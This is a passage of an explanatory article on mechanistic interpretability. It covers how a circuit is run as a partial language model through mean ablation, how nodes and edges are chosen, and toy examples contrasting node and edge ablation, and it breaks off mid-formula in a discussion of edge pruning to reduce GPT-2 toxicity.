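# Running a circuit as a partial language model: subgraphs, mean ablation and the do-operator

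## What does it mean to run only part of a language model?

A circuit is a subgraph of a language model's computational graph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. To test such a claim, researchers run the circuit as a model in its own right. They hold everything outside it at fixed values, usually averages over some set of inputs, compute the rest as normal, and check whether the behaviour remains. What it means to run a circuit depends on how the whole model computes its output.

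### The forward pass of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture used by GPT-2, Llama and most other language models. A transformer takes in text and computes a score for each possible next piece of text. One such computation, from input to scores, is called a forward pass.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, in a learned table called the embedding, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From then on there is one vector per token position, and the layers of the model update it in turn. GPT-2 small, the model that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, took apart, has twelve layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block, and neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes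 something from it and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this accumulating vector the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP block in layer $i$. The stream at any depth is therefore a running sum of the embedding and whatever the layers so far have added.

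Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, or 144 in all. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own matrix and summing the results, so we can speak of the contribution of a single head.

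The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feedforward network) works at each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, puts each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for one of the values just after the nonlinear function. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the block multiplies by the neuron's activation (its value on the current input) and adds to the stream. Even Pythia-1b, a fairly small open model studied in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), has 8,192 neurons in each of its sixteen layers, or 131,072 altogether.

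After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can rewrite the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the embedding. (This sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that models apply before each block and again at the end.) The terms depend on one another, because what a head in layer 9 adds depends on what earlier heads and neurons have put into the stream. This dependence causes much of the difficulty in isolating a part of the model.

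### From forward pass to graph

A computational graph records these dependencies. Its nodes are the quantities that the forward pass computes, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second takes the first directly as an input. For example, a toy transformer with no MLPs might have two layers, with attention head A in the first and head B in the second. At a single position, head A takes the embedding as input, and head B takes the residual stream, which by then is the embedding plus A's output. The logits are computed from the embedding and the outputs of both heads. The graph therefore has six edges and four routes from the embedding to the logits, including a direct one that skips both heads.

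In a real transformer, the same reasoning puts an edge between every component and every later one, because they all use the same running sum. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorized view and present it alongside two other ways to draw the same network, all of which compute the same function. No edge points from a later layer or token to an earlier one, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the standard definition of a circuit as a subgraph of this graph selected for a target behaviour. Whether the components are whole heads, single neurons or something else is a separate decision.

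### Why a part cannot simply run alone

Suppose someone claims that head B alone accounts for the toy model's behavior and that head A is irrelevant. We could test this by removing A and running B. But B's input is the embedding plus A's output, so removing A still means choosing a value for its output. Leaving that term out of the sum sets it to zero, which may be a value that A's output never takes on real text.

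Wang and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, noting that zero is an arbitrary value and that later nodes may rely on a node's average activation "as an implicit bias term". As an invented example, suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\, p + q - 5)$, where $p$ comes from a node inside the circuit and $q$ from a node outside it. On ordinary text, $q$ stays between 3 and 5, with an average of 4. Deleting the outside node leaves $\max(0,\, p - 5)$, which is 0 for every $p$ up to 5. The circuit would fail the test, although the only thing missing is a roughly constant 4 that training had built into the threshold. With $q$ held at 4, the neuron still tracks $p$, and its activation is 0, 1 and 2 when $p$ is 1, 2 and 3.

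Ablating a node means overwriting its activation so that it no longer carries its own information about the input. Any ablation needs a rule for choosing the new value, which might be zero, an average, the node's activation on some other sentence, or a constant found by optimisation. A circuit's output isn't fully specified without this rule, so recent papers build it into their definitions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit only together with a "patching setting", which states which activations are replaced and where the replacements come from. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes $f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$ for the circuit $C$ run on input $x$ with everything outside the circuit, its complement $\overline{C}$, fixed at $\alpha$.

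One way to avoid choosing a baseline among activations is to ablate pieces of the model's weights, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does. Most work ablates activations instead, and anyone who removes nodes from the graph still has to choose a baseline.

### Two tasks and a way to measure them

Two small tasks recur throughout this literature. Each has a clear right answer and a clear wrong one, and the right answer depends on a specific detail in the sentence.

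Wang and colleagues introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from fifteen templates, filling in random names, places and objects, so they could average over many examples of the task.

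Subject-verb agreement is an older task, which linguists and computer scientists have used for about a decade to probe the grammar of language models. After "The keys to the cabinet" the next word should be "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. According to Yao and colleagues, even a minimal circuit for this must recognise and store the number of the subject, carry it to the position where the verb comes next, and promote the matching verb form. The distance between subject and verb has no fixed limit, so a simple statistical model of neighbouring words cannot solve the task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) adapted earlier data into the benchmark that Arora and colleagues also use. Its four sentence structures differ in what stands between subject and verb.

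Each agreement sentence is paired with one that differs only in the number of the subject, here "The key to the cabinet". Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only when the model gets both sentences right, because they found that the Pythia models always preferred the singular verb early in training. A model that does this gets every singular sentence right without having learned anything about agreement. By this standard, none of their models had reached 2% accuracy at training step 512.

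The usual measure of performance on both tasks is the logit difference, the model's logit for the correct next token minus its logit for a chosen wrong one. On the IOI sentence above it is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

A positive logit difference means that the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, because softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences. On a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" would be about 35 times as probable as "John". The "agreement gap" that Yao and colleagues report is the same kind of average log ratio, taken between the two verb forms, and it is 3.48 for pythia-1b at the end of training.

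The logit difference isolates the choice between the two names, which is the part of the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain. The probability of the correct name also depends on how much probability the model gives to other words. In the same experiment, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of sentences but gave it an average probability of only 49%, so much of the remaining probability must go to words that are neither name. The drawback of the logit difference is that it could stay unchanged even if an ablation made a third word the most likely.

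### How a circuit came to have an output

The word "circuit" entered the field as a name for part of a network's structure, without any notion of running that part. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and defined a circuit as a subgraph made up of features and the weighted edges between them. A circuit in this sense has no output of its own. A feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. Their method was largely to look at the weights. In one example, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one were positive along the shape of a curve and slightly negative or zero around it, so they concluded that the later unit detects short tangent pieces along the curve. They held that such claims were falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit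 should be able to predict what happens when the weights change.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that because the whole model $M$ defines a function $M(x)$ from an input to logits, a circuit $C$ should define a function $C(x)$ too. To compute it, they "knocked out" every node outside $C$ and read off the logits. Setting these nodes to zero gave noisy results, so they set each one to its average activation over a reference distribution, a chosen set of inputs. This is called mean ablation. The circuit they tested this way has 26 attention heads, which make up 1.1% of the nodes when a head is counted separately at each token position. But they never intervened on the MLP blocks, so all twelve kept running in every test, and $C(x)$ uses much more of GPT-2 small than 1.1% suggests.

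The notation took a little longer to settle. In March 2024, Marks and colleagues used the symbol $do$, from the theory of causation, for the effect of overwriting a single node, but they described in plain words the run with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated. Later that year, Miller and colleagues used $do$ for the whole partial model, writing it as $M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}))$ for every activation $a$ outside the circuit. The $do$ means that the experimenter sets the value instead of letting the network compute it. Miller and colleagues deliberately left $\tilde{a}$ unspecified, because their paper is about how much the results change with the choice of value.

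Arora and colleagues filled the slot with the mean. They work with circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where they found that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on the agreement benchmark, and they define running such a circuit as

$$C(x) := M\big(x;\ do(v = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}}[v(d)])\ \text{for } v \in \overline{V}\big).$$

Here $v(d)$ is the activation of node $v$ on input $d$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset that supplies the averages, and $\overline{V}$ is the set of nodes outside the circuit. The formula defines the circuit's output on $x$ as the full model's output on $x$ when each node outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation over $\mathcal{D}$ and the nodes in the circuit compute their values as usual. Without the bar over the $V$, the formula would describe the opposite experiment, in which the circuit is ablated and the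 rest of the model runs.

The circuit outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary, just as the full model does, so we can calculate the logit difference in the same way. For the sentence about the store, we subtract the logit that $C(x)$ gives to "John" from the one it gives to "Mary", then compare the result with the full model's logit difference.

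## What can count as a node or an edge of a circuit?

The formula for $C(x)$ fixes every node outside the circuit, so its result depends on what we choose as nodes. The forward pass doesn't determine this choice, since we can treat an MLP block's output as one node or each of the block's neurons as a node and get the same logits. Miller and colleagues call this choice the granularity of the graph, and they list earlier work that used whole layers, attention heads, neurons, subspaces of activations and learned features. A circuit of 26 heads is therefore hard to compare with a circuit of 100 neurons, and neither count means much unless we know the total number of nodes in its graph.

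### Attention heads and whole MLP blocks

GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so a person can examine them one at a time. Wang and colleagues did this for the heads and sorted the 26 in their circuit into seven classes by function. On the sentence about the store, for example, three Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John".

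One head can redirect another's attention because a head takes three kinds of input from the residual stream. It computes a query vector from the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with a key determines how much weight that position gets, and the value is what the head copies from it. Many graphs therefore give each head three separate inputs. The S-Inhibition Heads act on the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which changes where those heads attend but not what they copy from a given position.

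The drawback of such large units is that a circuit must include everything a head does or leave the head out. Marks and colleagues object that components of this size are generally polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Some heads in the IOI circuit have more than one use. Induction heads were already known to continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the logit of B when A appears again. On the IOI task, Wang and colleagues found that the output of these heads instead carries the position of the first "John" to the S-Inhibition Heads.

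### Neurons before and after the down-projection

An MLP block contains two lists of numbers that could serve as nodes. If $h$ is the vector of neuron activations, the block's output (leaving out any bias) is

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\, h,$$

where the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ is the block's last matrix. The nodes could be the coordinates of $h$ or the coordinates of $m$, and researchers have used the word "neuron" for both. Marks and colleagues apply it to any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinear function comes before it. The narrower definition from Ferrando and colleagues covers only $h$.

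The coordinates of $h$ form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture singles out these axes. Here it is the nonlinear function, which acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have inputs $(3, -3)$ and the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is $(3, 0)$. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, which gives about $(4.24, 0)$, then apply the function and rotate back, the result is $(3, -3)$, because there was no negative number to remove. The choice of axes changes the result, so training can favour solutions in which individual neurons line up with useful distinctions. Llama's MLP blocks have a gated design that multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, which also treats each coordinate separately.

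No such operation acts on $m$, which goes straight into the residual stream. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, the numbers in the stream's coordinates would change but the model would compute the same logits (again setting layer normalisation aside). So we have no particular reason to expect coordinate 17 of $m$ to mean anything.

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this is why their circuits on the agreement benchmark were about 100 times smaller with the coordinates of $h$ as nodes than with those of $m$. In support, they show that the estimated effects of single nodes are more spread out for $h$, with more extreme values, so the few nodes with the largest effects account for more of the total. That explains how the circuits can be small, but it doesn't show that the privileged basis is the cause.

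Using an MLP block's neurons as nodes, instead of the block itself, gives finer control without changing the effect of mean-ablating the whole block. The block's output $m$ is a linear function of its neuron activations $h$, so fixing every neuron at its average also fixes $m$ at its average. The two graphs differ when only some of the neurons are frozen. In an ordinary model, each neuron adds to nearly every coordinate of $m$, so no choice of output coordinates can isolate the contribution of, say, ten neurons.

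Circuits that use neurons as nodes can be large. To study how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons for a single question. They picked out by hand 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They list the difficulty of interpreting circuits this large as a limitation of their method.

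### Learned features and the error term

Marks and colleagues use units that the model doesn't contain in any explicit form. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it gives

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In Marks and colleagues' graph, every feature activation and every error term at each token position is a node.

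The error nodes keep the graph faithful to the original model, rather than to an approximate copy of it. Since $\epsilon(x)$ is defined as whatever the features miss, the terms add up to exactly $x$ and the logits stay the same. But an error node is a whole vector with no interpretation, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to count one as equal to a single neuron. They therefore also tested their feature circuits with error nodes removed. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. This is probably because the stream carries everything the earlier layers have added, while an attention or MLP output is only one term in that sum.

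Researchers still disagree about whether features make better nodes than neurons. Crowdworkers who rated units from the small model Pythia-70M found features significantly more interpretable than neurons. However, that comparison uses "neuron" in Marks and colleagues' broad sense, so the result may not hold for MLP activations in particular. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits, and they argue that it makes sense to exhaust the neuron basis before turning to learned dictionaries, which introduce reconstruction errors. A feature circuit also depends on the dictionary used, because a different autoencoder would give different nodes for the same model.

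### Single weights

An edge can be an individual weight if the model has few enough nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The nodes correspond to rows and columns of the weight matrices. A node can be a neuron, a single coordinate of the vectors inside an attention head, or a point where a block takes input from, or adds to, one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron takes input from one coordinate and adds to another, has three nodes and two edges.

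In an ordinary transformer this definition would be useless, because almost every weight is nonzero and nearly every neuron would be connected to every coordinate of the residual stream. Sparse weights also mean that the stream's axes are no longer interchangeable, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros.

Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The two neurons and the two coordinates used inside the head have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit needs only 9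 of them. Because these components have so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the circuit without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about their circuit for counting nested brackets, whose main components have 283 edges.

### One unit at several positions

A head or neuron runs at every token position, with the same weights but different inputs. Wang et al. and Arora et al. treat the same unit at two positions as two nodes. Gao et al. treat it as a single node, so when they delete a node, they freeze it at every position.

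Treating a head at each position as a separate node makes a large difference to the count. Wang and colleagues report that their 26 heads are 1.1% of the total, which implies about 2,300 pairs of a head and a position, or 144 heads at roughly 16 positions. If we merged the positions, the same circuit would contain 26 of 144 heads, or 18%.

Merging positions also changes which parts of the model run. In the position-specific circuit, a Name Mover Head computes its output normally at the last token and stays frozen everywhere else. With merged positions, every head in the circuit would run at every token, giving about 400 active head-position pairs instead of 26. The circuit could then pass the test partly because of heads running at positions where nobody has claimed they matter.

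Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, argue that merging positions also causes methods to select the wrong components. Automatic methods usually score each edge at each position and then add up the scores. An edge that strongly helps the correct answer at one position and strongly hurts it at another can end up with a total near zero. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. To measure the cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task twice, once by adding up the signed scores across positions and once by adding up their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of sentences.

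Position-specific nodes require a position to mean the same thing across inputs, but the fourth token might be a name in one sentence and a preposition in the next. Wang and colleagues labelled a few positions by role, such as the second mention of the subject and the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues extend the idea by dividing each input into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can fill the same slot. The spans must still come in the same order in every input, so Haklay and colleagues put IOI sentences that mention John first in a separate dataset from those that mention Mary first.

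### Which edges belong to the circuit?

If we ignore positions and treat each head and MLP block as one unit, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes in the factorized view: the embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the logits. These nodes have 32,491 edges between them if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Haklay and colleagues give each position its own copy of every node and add edges for the information that attention carries between positions. Their graph grows with prompt length, and on IOI sentences it averages about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

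Unless we say otherwise, a circuit specified by a set of nodes includes every edge of the full graph between those nodes. This is called the induced subgraph. In the toy transformer with heads A and B, suppose the circuit consists of the embedding, head B and the logits. The induced subgraph keeps three of the full graph's six edges: from the embedding to B, from B to the logits, and from the embedding directly to the logits. Someone who believes that the direct edge does nothing could drop it and claim a smaller circuit with the same nodes.

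An edge-level claim can be more specific than a node-level one. As Miller and colleagues point out, two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not. For example, heads A and B might both contribute to the logits even if B doesn't use A's output. A list of nodes can't show this, and testing it requires cutting only the edge from A to B while both heads keep running.

The IOI circuit has been treated both as a set of nodes and as a set of edges. Wang and colleagues describe it as an induced subgraph, but their diagram has arrows only between certain classes of heads, and Miller and colleagues read it as a claim about edges. The original test could not have shown that the arrows were right, because it froze nodes and left every connection among the 26 heads open, including those missing from the diagram.

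Researchers also disagree about what an edge is. Gao and colleagues define it as a single weight. When Wang and colleagues looked for the direct effect of one head on another, they included routes through MLP blocks and excluded only those through other heads, so an arrow in their diagram can stand for many edges of the factorized graph. Arora and colleagues began their search for edges with the top 1,000 neurons, which allows up to about 500,000 edges. They scored each pair with and without the influence that passes through intermediate neurons, and scoring only direct influence gave better circuits. Haklay and colleagues similarly criticise feature circuits for allowing an edge between two features that are not directly connected in the computational graph.

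### How the nodes get chosen

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working backwards from the logits to the heads that influenced each component they had already identified. This is too slow for graphs with thousands of nodes. Arora and colleagues and Marks and colleagues instead estimate how much each node affects the logit difference and keep the nodes with the highest scores. Gao and colleagues learn an on-off switch for each node, using an objective that rewards good performance on the task and penalises large circuits, and in some cases remove leftover nodes by hand. Whichever method is used, running the circuit requires only the final list of nodes or edges.

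### What keeps running regardless

The formula for $C(x)$ freezes nodes outside the circuit, but not parts of the model that researchers never defined as nodes. Those parts keep running in every test, including that of the empty circuit, and they aren't counted in the circuit's size.

Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks, layer normalisation and embeddings running, so their 1.1% is a share of attention heads only. In early experiments, the model still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP block after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all eleven of those blocks at once. They were therefore testing whether 26 heads are enough when the MLP blocks can respond to whatever those heads add to the stream.

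When the nodes are instead MLP neurons, as in the main experiments of Arora and colleagues, the formula freezes neurons and leaves every attention head running. The roughly one hundred neurons that control subject-verb agreement are a small share of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the circuit also relies on all the attention heads to carry information from the subject to the verb. We can't tell from either this circuit or the IOI circuit how small a part of the whole model could do its task, because each was selected from only one kind of component.

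Researchers sometimes leave part of the circuit out of the evaluation. Marks and colleagues found that nodes in the early layers mostly respond to specific words, and the sentences they used to find the circuit contained different words from those they used to test it, so they left out the first third of the circuit. Their scores are evidence about how the model uses the subject's number after it has processed the words, but the evaluation largely doesn't test how the model first recognizes a noun as singular or plural.

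## How is the partial model run, step by step?

To run a circuit from its list of nodes, we first run the unmodified model on the reference data and store the average activation of every node. Then we run the model on a new input and overwrite the activation of each node outside the circuit with its stored average.

```
STORE THE MEANS (once)
    for each input d in the reference data:
        run the unmodified model on d
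        record the activation of every node
    for each node v:
        mean[v] = average of the recorded activations of v

RUN THE CIRCUIT (for each new input x)
    for each node v, in the order the model computes them:
        compute v from the current values of its inputs
        if v is outside the circuit:
            replace v with mean[v]
    return the logits
```

In the second stage, we have to overwrite a node's value before any later node uses it. A single pass is enough because the graph has no cycles, so everything that feeds into a node has its final value by the time the model reaches that node. Computing a node outside the circuit and then discarding the result is extra work, but it is easier than rewriting the model to skip that node.

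The stored averages come from the unmodified model. We don't recompute them after ablating something, so we can use the same averages to test any circuit on the same graph.

### A toy network

A network with three nodes is small enough to run by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(2h_1 + 2h_2 - 3), \qquad y = h_3 + h_2.$$

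ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $h_3$ is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output $y$ stands in for the logits. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 (with $x_1$ written first), the full network outputs 0, 1, 0 and 2.

For the first stage, we use all four inputs as reference data. The averages over these inputs are 0.5 for $h_1$, 0.5 for $h_2$ and 0.25 for $h_3$. The choice of reference data is much less obvious for language.

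Suppose the proposed circuit consists of $h_1$ and $h_3$, which leaves only $h_2$ outside it. On input 11, the network computes $h_1 = 1$ and keeps it. It then computes $h_2 = 1$, which we replace with 0.5. This gives $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(2 + 1 - 3) = 0$ and then $y = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$. On the other inputs $h_1$ is no larger, so $h_3$ is 0 there too. The partial model therefore outputs 0.5 on every input, even though it includes the node that detects 11.

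### Kept nodes recompute

On input 11, $h_3$ is 1 in the full network but 0 in the partial model, although it belongs to the circuit and we never overwrote it. Keeping a node means keeping the rule that computes it, and here that rule gives a different activation because its inputs have changed. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* defines a circuit's output in the same way, by running the retained computation forward on the new input.

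We could instead have restored $h_3$ to its value in the full network. With $h_2$ still fixed at 0.5 where it enters $y$, the outputs would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the partial model would distinguish 11 from the other inputs. That requires information about $x_2$, and we were supposed to have removed the only node that carries it. The information gets in through the restored value of $h_3$, which the full network computed using the real $h_2$.

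Some published tests do insert original values. Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier works and found that four ablated the complement. The other three inserted activations from the original input into the circuit's components while the model ran on a different input, such as a corrupted sentence with a different correct answer. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets information from the original input travel along edges outside the circuit. The edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$ in the toy network is one example. Overwriting the complement and letting the circuit recompute blocks this route.

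The model also recomputes the parts that were not defined as nodes. In the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, the attention heads take the altered residual stream as input, so a head may attend to different tokens than it does in the full model. Their method for choosing neurons holds attention weights constant to reduce the compute needed for its estimates, but they run the final test on the original model, where the attention weights can change.

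### The same procedure in a language model

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used the procedure on three Llama models to test whether the same MLP neurons compute a sum when it is written as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They got the means by running the model on a large set of number pairs that they didn't use in the evaluation. To test a candidate circuit, they replaced the activation of every MLP neuron outside it, from layer 16 onwards and at every token position, with that neuron's mean. They left the attention heads and the earlier neurons unchanged.

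They chose layer 16 partly because of results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, the probes could reliably recover the answer from about the same layer onwards in all three formats. The test therefore examines how the later layers use the numbers in the prompt after the earlier layers have run unmodified.

In this setup, nothing changes before the MLP block of layer 16, so the kept neurons in that block receive the same input as in the full model and have their original activations. From the next layer on, the stream contains constants in place of what most of the layer 16 neurons would have added. The activations of the kept neurons in these later layers are recomputed from the altered stream, and their outputs alter it further for the layers above.

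Each position gets its own average, so positions must again be matched across prompts of different lengths. Naganna and colleagues count backwards from the last token, where the model predicts the answer. The last token of a short equation then gets averages taken from the last tokens of other prompts.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead counts positions from the beginning. For example, its average for the fifth position uses every reference input with at least five tokens. If the new prompt is longer than any reference input, the extra positions get an average over all positions. (That experiment overwrites the circuit and leaves the complement running, but it stores the averages in the same way.) Counting from the beginning is harmless when all the prompts follow one template. If prompt lengths vary, the last token of a short prompt could get an average taken from the middle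 of longer ones.

### Cutting a single edge

When we fixed $h_2$ at 0.5, we changed what both $h_3$ and $y$ received. To cut only the edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$, we compute $h_2$ as usual and pass its real value to $y$, but pass its average to $h_3$.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines edge ablation by treating a node as a function with numbered inputs. An edge records which earlier node supplies which input, and ablating the edge means replacing that one input with another value. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes the same operation. When one of a node's incoming edges is missing from the circuit, the node receives a value stored from another run for that input. The procedure works through the graph in order, using stored values along the missing edges and current values along the rest, until it reaches the output.

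In a transformer, a component receives the sum of the earlier outputs, so we can change one term by subtraction. If $s_B$ is the sum that receiver $B$ takes from the residual stream, $a$ is the sender's activation and $\bar{a}$ is its stored average, we replace $s_B$ with

$$s_B - a + \bar{a}.$$

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe this operation for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, but they take the replacement value from another prompt instead of an average. They make the change before the receiver normalises its input. Normalisation divides the whole sum by a number that depends on every term, so afterwards we could not swap one term without accounting for the others.

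In the toy network, cutting the edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$ turns $2h_1 + 2h_2 - 3$ into $2h_1 - 2$. This is never positive, so $h_3$ stays at 0 and the output is $h_2$. Cutting the edge from $h_2$ to $y$ leaves $h_3$ unchanged but makes the output $h_3 + 0.5$.

| What we replace with the average | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full network) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Node $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
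| Only the edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the edge from $h_2$ to $y$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last row matches the outputs we got when we mistakenly restored $h_3$ to its original value. Doing so was equivalent to testing a different circuit with the edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$ still in place.

If we cut several edges at once, we have to subtract the sender's current activation, which may differ from its activation in the full model. Suppose we cut the edges from $h_2$ to $h_3$ and from $h_3$ to $y$, and run the network on input 11. The first cut lowers $h_3$ from 1 to 0. For the second, we should subtract that 0 from $y$ and add the average of 0.25, which gives $y = 1.25$. Subtracting the original 1 would give 0.25, because we would have removed a contribution that was no longer there. With only one cut, nothing upstream of the sender has changed, so its current and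 original activations are the same.

### Why node ablation is the blunter tool

Ablating a node has the same effect as cutting all of its outgoing edges. $h_2$ has only two, but a node in a transformer usually has many more. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) represent GPT-2 small as a graph with 11,611 edges, instead of the 32,491 given earlier, because they count each head's three inputs as one. In their graph, a head in the first layer sends its output to 132 later heads, 12 MLP blocks and the logits, so ablating it cuts 145 edges at once. For this reason, Miller and colleagues call node ablation the least specific method and warn that it may have unintended side effects.

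Node ablation therefore can't show which of a node's connections matter. Suppose someone claims that $h_2$ is useful only because it helps $h_3$ detect 11. Ablating $h_2$ makes the output 0.5 everywhere, which doesn't settle the claim. Cutting only the edge from $h_2$ to $y$ refutes it, because the output changes on all four inputs even though $h_3$ still works perfectly. So $h_2$ must also matter through its direct connection to $y$.

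Lieberum and colleagues describe the difference in terms of total and direct effects. If A affects B both directly and through a third node, intervening on A measures the total effect, while intervening on the edge from A to B measures only the direct effect. On input 11, ablating $h_2$ lowers the toy network's output by 1.5. Cutting its direct edge to $y$ lowers the output by 0.5, and cutting its edge to $h_3$ lowers it by 1. These two effects add up to the total because $y$ is a plain sum, but they might not if $y$ were a nonlinear function of its inputs.

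The distinction mattered in practice when Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They first calculated what each head and MLP block adds directly to the logits of the four letters, and picked out 45 components with large positive effects. Then they replaced each component's activation with its activation on another question to measure its total effect.

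Direct and total effects agreed only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect would suggest. Further experiments indicated that it mostly works by carrying information that other heads use to find the correct letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, though they suggested that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong.

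Li and colleagues prefer edges because a single component can take part in several unrelated behaviours. If a head contributes to toxic text along one route and to ordinary grammar along another, ablating the head damages both, while cutting an edge might damage only one. They tested the approach by trying to make GPT-2 small less toxic. They gave every edge a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and let the receiver take

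$$w\,v_A + (1 - w)\,\mu_A,$$

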